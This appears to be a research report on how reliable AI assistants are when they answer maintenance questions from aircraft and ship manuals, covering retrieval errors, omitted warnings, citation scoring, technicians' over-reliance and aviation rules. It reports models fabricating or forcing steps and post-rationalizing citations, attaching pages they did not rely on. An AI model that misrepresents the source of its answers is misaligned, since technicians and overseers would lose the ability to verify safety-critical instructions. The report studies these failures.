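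A common safeguard checks whether each step in an answer exists in the source documents. Every forced mapping passes this check, and copying the step word for word doesn't help because the wording isn't the problem. Gil de Avalle and colleagues argue that a separate check should compare what the technician has just reported with the arrows leaving the current step.

### Wording, recovery and instructions

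Models had the most trouble with reports that sounded as if they belonged in the procedure. About half of the added reports described a symptom that the flowchart had no branch for, such as a faint scoring mark on a guide rail. The forced mapping rate for these reports ranged from 24.0% to 78.2%. For unrelated questions, such as where to find a safety document for an audit, the rate was about 10% or less for nine of the ten models.

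Gil de Avalle and colleagues conclude that shared vocabulary drives forced mapping. The results from all ten models fit that conclusion, but shared subject matter could also explain them, because a new symptom on the same machine is closer to the procedure in both subject and wording. A better test would take a symptom that the procedure doesn't cover and describe it once in the manual's terms and once in everyday words.

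After an error, models recovered only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time, whereas they gave the right next step 70.1% to 85.0% of the time in conversations with no off-procedure reports. The technician's lines were fixed in advance, which affects this result because the scripted technician ignores the bad advice and continues along the original path. A real technician might object, which could correct the model, or might follow the advice, which would leave both of them in the wrong part of the flowchart. Abstaining did not cause the same trouble. After a correct abstention, models wrongly declined the next valid report at most 0.5% of the time.

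The prompt also contributed to forced mapping. In the original version, the instruction to suggest "exactly ONE next diagnostic action per turn" came before the instruction not to suggest a step when nothing matched. In an appendix experiment, the researchers reran the off-procedure reports on the three models that had abstained best, using a prompt that presented suggesting a step and abstaining as equal options. Forced mapping fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points, to between 9.0% and 11.6%.

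The researchers describe the second prompt as a laboratory control, not a prompt operators could deploy, but its printed wording still calls for the next step whenever one applies, so it looks usable. They didn't measure whether it also makes models decline reports that do fit the procedure. Until someone does, an operator could reasonably try the prompt but should also test it on ordinary questions. Even with this prompt, about one in ten off-procedure reports would still get a step that doesn't apply.

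The benchmark is also limited because its conversations are synthetic and all its flowcharts come from one manufacturer. A language model sorted the replies into the three results and agreed well with human labels on a sample of 100. Most of the disagreements were about whether a vague reply counted as forced mapping or abstention. The researchers estimate that this could shift the forced-mapping rate by up to 8.7 points for Qwen3 30B and by less than 4 for eight of the other models. None of the ten models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how an assistant built on one of those would perform.

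### The Fincantieri ship manuals

The models in the flowchart test were given the whole procedure. Rossi and colleagues tested the more usual arrangement, in which software first has to find the procedure. They used manuals from Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder, for a naval system that has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. To keep confidential documents away from outside services, they used small models that a company can run itself.

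Researchers asked about each of 25 sets of symptoms in four ways, using either the manual's own terms or looser synonyms, and either naming the document to look in or not. The four passages returned by the search included the right one 41% of the time when the question used the manual's terms and 19% of the time when it used synonyms.

The researchers then read the answers from the best model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They recorded whether each answer had all the steps, some of them, or an unrelated procedure, and whether it included extra steps. Subtracting the answers with extra steps from the complete ones shows how many were complete with nothing added.

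| How the technician asked | All steps, nothing added | All steps plus extra ones | Only some steps | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 36% | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, document named | 36% | 12% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, no document named | 12% | 12% | 20% | 56% |

Even with the best kind of question, only 9 of the 25 answers were complete and had nothing added, and with the worst kind, 3 were. Questions that combined two conditions, such as a compressor being switched off while its control shows the message "Oil", caused particular trouble.

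Rossi and colleagues suggest training operators to use the manual's terms, which would help the search. But if shared vocabulary encourages forced mapping, as the flowchart results suggest it might, a technician trained this way is more likely to get a confident wrong step when the manual doesn't cover the problem.

Automatic scoring missed much of the harm done by loosely worded questions. The researchers generated 135,000 answers, too many to read, and had three other language models rate how closely each matched the correct one. Those ratings were not much lower for loosely worded questions. But when people read some of the answers, the share with the wrong procedure rose from 8% for the best kind of question to 56% for the worst.

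The researchers also removed documents to see whether the model could work out a missing procedure. When they deleted the repair but left the symptoms in place, wrong answers to the best kind of question rose from 8% to 52%. With no documents at all, the model still gave every step for 28% of those questions. Some of the repairs are as simple as "Replace the accelerometer", which a model can guess. Rossi and colleagues consider this ability useful in an emergency if an expert checks the result. But for a technician who has to work from an approved procedure, a correct guess is still a fabrication. Because the model can guess correctly, a correct answer also doesn't prove that the assistant used the manual.

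### Did the warnings survive?

Rossi and colleagues graded steps but not warnings. In the Cessna study, Ha and colleagues included 100 questions about cautions and safety notes, and the search put the right page in its top five for 94.5% of them. But these questions asked for the caution directly. A technician is more likely to ask how to do the job, without knowing that a caution applies. Ha and colleagues did not count how many answers about procedures kept the relevant warnings.

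Some warnings were lost even when the question was about them. One question was about the caution for installing the GIA 63, an avionics unit, in its rack. The procedure starts on page 333 of the file, two figures follow, and the caution is on page 336. The search found page 333 but missed page 336 because it doesn't account for one page continuing another. Three of the other four pages it returned were about data computers and only mentioned the GIA 63. A model given those five pages can correctly describe the start of the job, but it doesn't have the caution to include in its answer.

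The scoring in the Cessna study could not have shown how often this happened. For 100 questions, Ha and colleagues compared the model's answer with a reference answer using BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The average score was 0.87. The answer that gave the correct torque for steel tubing, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, scored 0.866, slightly below average, so the average doesn't show how many answers were right. A long answer that omits one short line about the master switch would probably score only slightly lower than a complete one.

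Some of the same researchers later built an assistant for maintaining a Lycoming aircraft engine, which lists the tools for a job next to the procedure. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* reports that in a trial with eight questions, two of the tool lists were incomplete. For a third question, about removing a cylinder, the tool list was right but the procedure was cut short at a page break. A complete tool list could make a technician less likely to suspect that steps are missing.

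Eight questions are too few to give a failure rate, and the antenna and the GIA 63 are single cases. Still, these two cases show that an answer can omit a warning and seem complete. To measure how often this happens, a researcher would ask ordinary questions about how to do a job, then check each answer against a list of the warnings in the approved procedure.

### Right once and right every time

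Most of the models in these studies were small or, by the end of 2026, old. The best evidence on the consistency of the strongest current models comes from a test that doesn't use manuals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

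Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions.

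This means that small slips can lower the score sharply. Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times, so 23 of its 24 answers, or 96%, are right. For the fourth question, C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

| Model | Single answers right | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision questions only |
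|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The stricter score is closer to what an airline needs, because many technicians will ask about the same procedure in slightly different words. Scores fell furthest for the small, cheap models at the bottom of the table, which is a concern for assistants that must run offline on a tablet. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Asking again would not reveal those errors, because the model repeats the wrong answer.

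These figures are not error rates for maintenance. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their test is harder than an ordinary set of easy questions. Individual people got about 91% of the original questions right. The size of the gap between being right on one try and being right every time does carry over to maintenance.

One type of error, which resembles forced mapping, accounted for 8% of wrong answers. The model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or it accepted a false premise. A technician asks the same kind of question when their aircraft differs from the standard configuration in one respect.

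### Misread figures

Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting. Many wrong answers had only a count off by one or a single wrong element, and a technician would find those mistakes harder to spot than an absurd answer.

More reasoning effort helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was reduced, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Operators therefore can't expect to fix misread diagrams by increasing reasoning effort.

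Other visual tests were harder still. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also uses questions that people can answer. The best of eight models scored 65.6%, even with three tries at each question. Neither test uses maintenance drawings, but finding a part in a crowded drawing or following a wire across a diagram takes similar skills.

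*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) used real US military repair manuals to test four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. An expert wrote 60 questions about 12 diagrams, and each model received the diagram together with its parts list. Average scores ranged from 2.6 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (correct and complete). Models usually found the right area of the drawing, then missed a quantity or misread a part's designation. Sixty questions are too few to rank the models, and the test predates the strongest models in the table above.

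In a larger test, the models had to list every numbered part in 494 drawings. They recovered 61% to 87% of the item numbers. Kumar and colleagues counted an item as found if its number appeared in the list, even if the model had attached the wrong part to it, so these percentages overstate how many parts the models identified correctly. Kumar and colleagues also report cases where the model gave a correct part number or description but matched it to the wrong item in the drawing. In other cases, the model listed the first 10 to 15 parts of more than 30 and stopped. A technician who ordered parts from that list might not notice that some were missing until reassembly.

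## Do citations help a technician catch a wrong answer?

Most document-grounded assistants attach citations to their answers, usually links to manual pages, so that a technician who doubts an answer can check it. In one experiment with the general public, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links. The effect was small, and most people never opened a link. There seems to be no published trial of this with technicians.

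A citation can fail in three ways. The cited page may not support the claim. The page may support the claim, but the model may have taken it from somewhere else. Or the page may show that the answer is wrong, but the technician may never open it.

### Scoring an answer's citations

To score an answer, researchers usually split it into claims, each a single statement that they can check on its own. Three scores are common:

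- **Citation precision** is the number of citations that support their claim, divided by the number of citations.
- **Citation recall** is the number of claims with a supporting citation, divided by the number of claims.
- **The faithfulness score** is the number of claims that the supplied text supports, divided by the number of claims.

The supplied text is everything the search passed to the model. A claim can therefore count towards the faithfulness score even if its citation is wrong or missing.

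Suppose a technician is refitting a main wheel on a Model A aircraft, using a manual set that also covers the Model B. The search returns wheel pages for both models, and the assistant's answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Page cited | Does the supplied text support it for Model A? | Does the cited page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grease the bearings before fitting the wheel." | Model A, page 12 | Yes | Yes |
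| "Torque the axle nut to 75 inch-pounds." | Model B, page 13 | Yes, on Model A's page 13 | No |
| "Fit a new split pin through the nut." | Model A, page 14 | Yes | Yes |
| "Check the torque again after ten landings." | None | No | No citation |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%. The supplied text supports three of the four claims, so faithfulness is 75%.

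The wrong citation does no harm here, because both models require 75 inch-pounds. But if Model A required 90 and the search had missed its page 13, the same answer would give the technician the wrong torque. A checker that compared only the wording would find "75 inch-pounds" on the Model B page and accept the citation, raising precision to 3/3. The checker has to treat every claim as being about Model A, even though the answer doesn't repeat the model's name.

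Citations for trivial facts can also inflate the scores. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" and none for "three months". A maintenance answer could cite a page for the name of the part and none for the torque, so operators should score torques, part numbers and warnings separately.

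### Perfect scores on unsafe answers

Suppose the assistant drops the claim about ten landings and cites the right page for the torque. All three scores rise to 100%. Now suppose the approved procedure includes a warning not to lower the aircraft until the split pin is in. An answer without that warning still scores 100%, because the scores count only the claims and citations in the answer.

An answer about the wrong task can score 100% too. If the technician asks about the main wheel and the assistant accurately describes and cites the nose wheel procedure, the retrieved text supports every claim. Forced mapping can pass for the same reason.

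Checking the answer against a list of what it must contain would expose the omission. Here the list would consist of the three correct claims and the missing warning, so the answer would score 3/4. Experts need time to write such lists.

In *EngineTalk*, Maas, Smit and Linden describe an assistant that helps Dutch navy crews maintain ship engines. They rated the faithfulness score as highly relevant for evaluating it, but gave factual correctness limited relevance because it requires a set of reference answers, which is expensive. The faithfulness score is cheaper but misses omitted warnings. They reported neither score because they had trouble gathering representative test data, and relied on user feedback instead.

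### Error rates in legal research

Some of the best measurements of how often assistants that cite sources make mistakes come from law. Like maintenance assistants, legal research tools search large collections in which newer documents replace older ones, and the professionals who use them are responsible for the result.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

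In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI gave a legal standard for abortion cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A close equivalent in maintenance would be giving a torque value from a superseded manual.

These rates are out of date. LLRX, a legal research website, notes that the tests came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel that August. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so they don't show a simple trend.

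More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that many people, some of them without a lawyer, fail to check citations even when a court may penalize them for it. It doesn't show that the tools are getting worse, because more people use AI each year.

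### Can software check the citations?

An operator could have a second model check each citation before the technician sees the answer. In law, this kind of check works well for some errors and badly for others.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The models had to judge whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The strongest models were up to 97% accurate. They found contradictions more easily than missing support, and missing support is the problem with the claim about ten landings.

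Models were much worse at catching wrong citations when the source was real and on the right subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to passages that discussed the right legal topic but made a different point. They also accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page. Citing a torque page for the right nut on the wrong aircraft variant looks like the same kind of error, although nobody has run this test on maintenance manuals.

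False alarms are another problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could check each excerpt in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found (*R*) with the share of alarms that were real (*P*), was only 55.0%. Since F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), if both figures come from the same counts, *P* = (0.55 × 0.844) / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55), or about 41%, so roughly six in ten alarms were false. Technicians who saw that many false alarms would probably start ignoring the alarms.

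The agent also needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. That could be too slow for a technician in the middle of a job, but an operator could run the check in advance on the questions technicians ask most.

### Did the answer come from the cited page?

A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define citation faithfulness as follows. Let *A* be the set of passages supplied to the model, *s* a claim in the answer and *a* the passage cited for it. The citation is faithful if:

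- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*; and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*, meaning that the model relied on the passage to produce the claim.

The faithfulness score measures only whether the supplied text supports the claims, not where the model got them. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model can write identical text from a document or from memory, so a reader can't tell from the answer which one it used.

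Wallat and colleagues tested the problem indirectly on Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so if the model now cited the altered passage for the same statement, it had probably just matched the words.

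The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures measure how easily the planted words led the model to cite a passage, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful, although the paper's summary can give the impression that 57% were.

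Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They also measured how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing planted in it, and subtracted that:

Effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the effect was 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on questions about other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

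The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting, compared with 100% of the time with nothing planted, because the researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the effect was 10.6% to 19.7%.

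The missing control doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues got 57% for uncited passages, since the control rate there is zero by design. The two studies used different models, planted phrases and scoring rules, any of which could account for the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that in both experiments, a model told to answer from the passages might just be following instructions when it uses the planted words, since those words are in the passage.

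They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, and the agents weren't allowed to run their own searches. Still, the results give operators no reason to assume that a model that answers more accurately also cites more faithfully.

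The source of the model's number makes little difference to a technician who opens the cited page, confirms that it applies to the aircraft and finds the torque there. Citation faithfulness matters more to the operator, because manuals change. A model that learned a torque of "75" from an old revision might keep giving 75 after the manual changes to 90, while linking to the new page. The risk is realistic, since the model in the Fincantieri study could give complete instructions for some repairs without any documents.

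An operator can test whether the model relies on the cited page by changing a torque value in a test copy of the manual and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, the model isn't relying on the page. The operator should also ask how the software adds its citations. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a page to support it, so the citation can't show where the answer came from.

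### Do people open the citations?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw a reply from a fictional AI system, which was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, some had three links to real and mostly accurate sources, and some had both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong.

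| What came with the wrong answer | Gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Links | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% |

A maintenance assistant that paraphrases and cites its sources is most like the condition in the last row. Adding links to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points. As a rough illustration, at webAI's reported accuracy, an assistant would give about 111 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If technicians behaved like these participants, they would accept about 92 of those answers with an explanation alone and 85 if links were added.

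The effect was small partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong and had provided links, people who opened at least one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

Links also made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong. For wrong answers with no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

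Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they had links alone, but they also rejected more correct answers than when they had links and an explanation. With links alone, they were right 73.4% of the time when the AI was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. With links and an explanation, they were right 79.9% and 23.1% of the time. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, the two designs do equally well when 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) = 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 57%. If the AI is right more often than that, adding the explanation produces more right answers overall. But this calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and accepting a wrong torque value is worse than doubting a correct one, because the technician may use the wrong value on the aircraft instead of looking it up.

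Checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. The helicopter technicians in the eye-tracking study looked at their manual for only about 11 seconds at a time, so a link to the right page is much more likely to be useful than a link to the whole manual.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found even less checking. When 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions, they checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. The study counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as checking, so participants may have read the sources even less often.

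In one study, citations raised participants' trust in an answer even when the links were random ones from other people's questions, although valid links raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People who looked at the random links trusted those answers about as much as answers with no citations, so bad citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't look at them. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10, which doesn't show what they would do with the answer.

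### Over-reliance

Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is often called automation bias or over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the on-screen behavior of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they used an assistant whose replies contained planted errors. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the assistant's reply. Those who caught fewer copied more text and returned to the assistant's replies more often.

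Some of the people who relied too heavily on the assistant had doubts. They asked it follow-up questions, which is not an independent check, and then accepted the wrong information.

The participants had a time limit that made it hard to finish without the assistant, which may have encouraged them to rely on it. Technicians are often under time pressure too, but they know their equipment, and an experienced one might recognize an implausible torque value immediately. A trainee would be less likely to notice it.

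### What the cited page can reveal

Even a technician who opens every citation won't catch every error. The table lists what the technician would have to notice to catch each of the six failures from the previous section.

| Failure | What the technician would have to notice on the cited page |
|---|---|
| Wrong task retrieved | The title is for another job |
| Wrong applicability or revision | The serial numbers don't match the aircraft, or the revision date is old |
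| Fabrication | The step or value isn't there |
| Forced mapping | The step is there, but the conditions for it don't match the fault |
| Omitted step or warning | The page contains a step or warning that the answer left out |
| Misread figure | The drawing doesn't match the answer |

A fabricated number is probably the easiest error to catch, because the technician looks for it in the cited source and can't find it. If the cited procedure doesn't apply to the equipment being serviced, the technician still finds the number and may feel reassured. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar point about legal tools, that a reader who has the source may still not be able to tell easily whether it supports the answer.

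Technicians can't catch some errors by reading the cited page. An old page doesn't show that a newer revision exists, and a link to the first page of the GIA 63 procedure wouldn't show the caution three pages later. Assistants could help by displaying the applicability and revision beside each link and by opening the whole procedure instead of a cropped passage. Nobody has tested whether technicians would then catch more errors.

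### Trials with technicians and engineers

The EngineTalk team came close to studying whether citations help technicians catch wrong answers. Their assistant answers from engine manuals and old maintenance records and links to its sources. The team worried about automation bias, so they added disclaimers and encouraged crews to check the original documents. Crew members tried the assistant in feedback sessions and liked it.

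Maas and colleagues report no data from operational use and don't say how often crews opened the links. They say the assistant hallucinated, though not often enough to make it useless, but they give no rate. It was especially weak on numbers such as valve pressures and oil temperatures. They also hope the assistant will let people with less expertise start a job, but those people would be less able to spot a wrong answer.

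Other trials in technical fields also focus on whether answers are useful:

- Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026), in *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, built an assistant for more than 10,000 NASA documents. Their summary of the user study reports that it worked well for technical and non-technical users, and mentions no planted errors.
- *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an equipment assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Three staff members with experience of manufacturing equipment rated its answers to six questions.
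- Ha and colleagues had two certified technicians and two maintenance researchers review the questions and reference answers for the Cessna test, but did not test whether technicians could spot the assistant's mistakes.

Designers are nevertheless relying on human checks. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a drone-regulation assistant that must cite the passages it retrieves and leave critical conclusions to people. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it protects against a wrong answer only if people notice the error.

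A trial could measure whether citations help by giving technicians realistic jobs on training equipment and an assistant that is usually right. The researchers would plant a few errors in its answers, such as a torque for the wrong variant, a missing warning or a step from a similar task. A comparison group would get the same answers without links. Software should record whether technicians open the cited page and whether they catch the error before acting on it, because an observer may change how people behave. In research by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources about 64% of the time when they were thinking aloud for a researcher, but 26% of the time in the online experiment.

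## Must the technician read the manual itself?

US and European rules require technicians to work to current, approved instructions. Jo interprets them as also requiring technicians to read those instructions in the certified manual, which would rule out an assistant that rewords them. The wording of the US rule doesn't support this interpretation. The European rule comes closer to supporting it, because it covers the documents technicians use as well as the methods.

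### What the rules require

The US rule is in title 14 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* requires anyone who maintains an aircraft, engine or propeller to use the "methods, techniques, and practices" in the manufacturer's current manual or its Instructions for Continued Airworthiness (which explain how to keep the aircraft fit to fly), or other methods acceptable to the FAA. If the manufacturer recommends special equipment, the technician must use it or an equivalent that the FAA accepts. The finished work must leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition.

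In Europe, the Part-145 rules govern approved maintenance organizations. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.45 Maintenance data*, an organization "must hold and use applicable current maintenance data". Bentley (2017) quotes almost identical EU wording.

A companion rule, the UK CAA's *M.A.401 Maintenance data*, requires individuals as well as organizations to "use only applicable current maintenance data". Under the rule, applicable data includes requirements and information from the authority, airworthiness directives, instructions from the companies that hold the approval for the aircraft's design, and instructions that a maintenance organization has modified under Part-145.

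In 145.A.45, "applicable" data covers any aircraft, component or process that the organization has approval to work on. A company approved for both Model A and Model B therefore has to hold the data for both. An assistant limited to "applicable" data in this sense could still give a technician working on Model A the torque for Model B.

According to *Maintenance data*, a page of answers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, an organization must not perform or release maintenance if the maintenance data is unavailable or out of date. Releasing means certifying that the work is complete and the aircraft can return to service. The organization must also record which data it used, though for a manual the revision status may be enough. If an assistant's answer doesn't show the revision, the technician has to open the manual to complete that record.

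Manufacturers also customize the data for large aircraft. EASA explains that a maintenance company normally can't get the customized version from the manufacturer without a contract for that aircraft. When the airline supplies it, the company must control that copy during the job. An assistant loaded with a generic manual for the aircraft type could therefore search the wrong document, even if it is current.

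### Does a rewritten answer break the rules?

Jo cites the US rule to argue that technicians must read the certified manual even when an AI system's version means exactly the same thing, but the rule is about methods and does not mention reading, viewers or software. On its wording, a technician who does every prescribed step correctly has used the prescribed method, whether the steps came from the manual, a reworded answer or memory. Following a wrong answer breaks the rule, which makes no exception for technicians who trusted the software.

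US technicians can already work from text that the manufacturer didn't write. Under section 43.13, an airline can comply by following the methods in its own maintenance manual, unless the FAA notifies it otherwise. The FAA has also accepted instructions modified under the European system. *FAA Clarifies Use of MMI*, from ARSA, a US trade association for repair stations, quotes an FAA letter stating that such instructions, if approved, satisfy section 43.13(a). European rules have long allowed maintenance organizations to copy maintenance data accurately onto their own work cards.

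In all three cases, an organization takes responsibility for the text before a technician uses it. A language model writes a new answer to each question, and normally nobody checks that answer before the technician uses it. The examples therefore show that the manufacturer's exact wording isn't always required, but not that an unreviewed paraphrase is acceptable.

Jo has a better argument under the European rule, which requires people to "use only" data from listed sources. A language model isn't one of those sources, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that a technician who works from an AI-written summary alone hasn't used maintenance data. Reading the summary, then opening the approved page and working from that, mostly avoids this problem.

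The table shows what the wording of the two rules suggests. It is an interpretation, because neither text addresses AI.

| What the technician does | US rule | European rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a summary, then works from the approved page | Complies | Complies |
| Works from an accurate summary without opening the page | Probably complies, because the method is right | Doubtful, because the summary isn't listed data |
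| Works from a summary with a wrong value | Does not comply, unless the FAA would accept the result as another method | Does not comply |

Neither rule clearly forbids an assistant from displaying a paraphrase. The legal requirement applies to what the technician works from. Employers can be stricter than the law, and some of webAI's customers have rules against generated text.

### What have regulators decided about AI?

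Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have ruled on whether a technician may work from an AI-written answer. More generally, EASA (2026) argued in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification means formally showing that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

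Suppose an assistant answers "75 inch-pounds" and links to the page. A technician who applies that torque without opening the page to check the value and its conditions is relying on an unverified answer. The same assistant could satisfy or violate EASA's principle, depending on whether its users check. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, so an operator shouldn't take a link as evidence that the technician verified the answer.

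In the same paper, EASA also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a maintenance assistant, the operator would have to show that technicians open the manual page even on a late night shift.

Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will extend it to generative AI later. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described EASA as moving toward such requirements.

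In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest AI concept paper for comment. According to an unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft explicitly covers large language models and would allow ready-made ones, with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be. The concept paper gives an airline some idea of what evidence EASA may ask for, though it isn't law. EASA clearly expects AI to be used in maintenance, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists troubleshooting support among the uses of AI.

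The FAA's documents are less directly relevant. Its *N 1370.51 Generative AI Tools and Services* gives "a chatbot that can query documents" as an example of something an FAA office might want, but the notice governs the agency's staff. The FAA has also drafted new guidance on electronic signatures, records and manuals. ARSA's *The Exposure Edition* (2026) reports that the association commented on the draft in the first quarter of 2026. That guidance would be a natural place to address AI-written answers. Until a regulator addresses them, an airline that wants technicians to work from AI-written answers should ask its own inspectors beforehand and get the reply in writing.

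### How nuclear plants grade their procedures

Nuclear power plants decide in advance how closely workers must follow the written text of each procedure. US plants commonly use three levels, although the definitions vary. The last column of the table gives one way an assistant could apply the same idea.

| Level | How the worker uses the procedure | Possible reply from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
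| Continuous use | Keeps it open at the job and reads each step before doing it | Opens the whole procedure and gives no summary |
| Reference use | Keeps it at the job, may do some parts from memory, and checks back to confirm that every step is done | Opens or quotes the relevant part, with its conditions |
| Information use | May do the task from memory and looks things up when needed | May answer in its own words, with a link |

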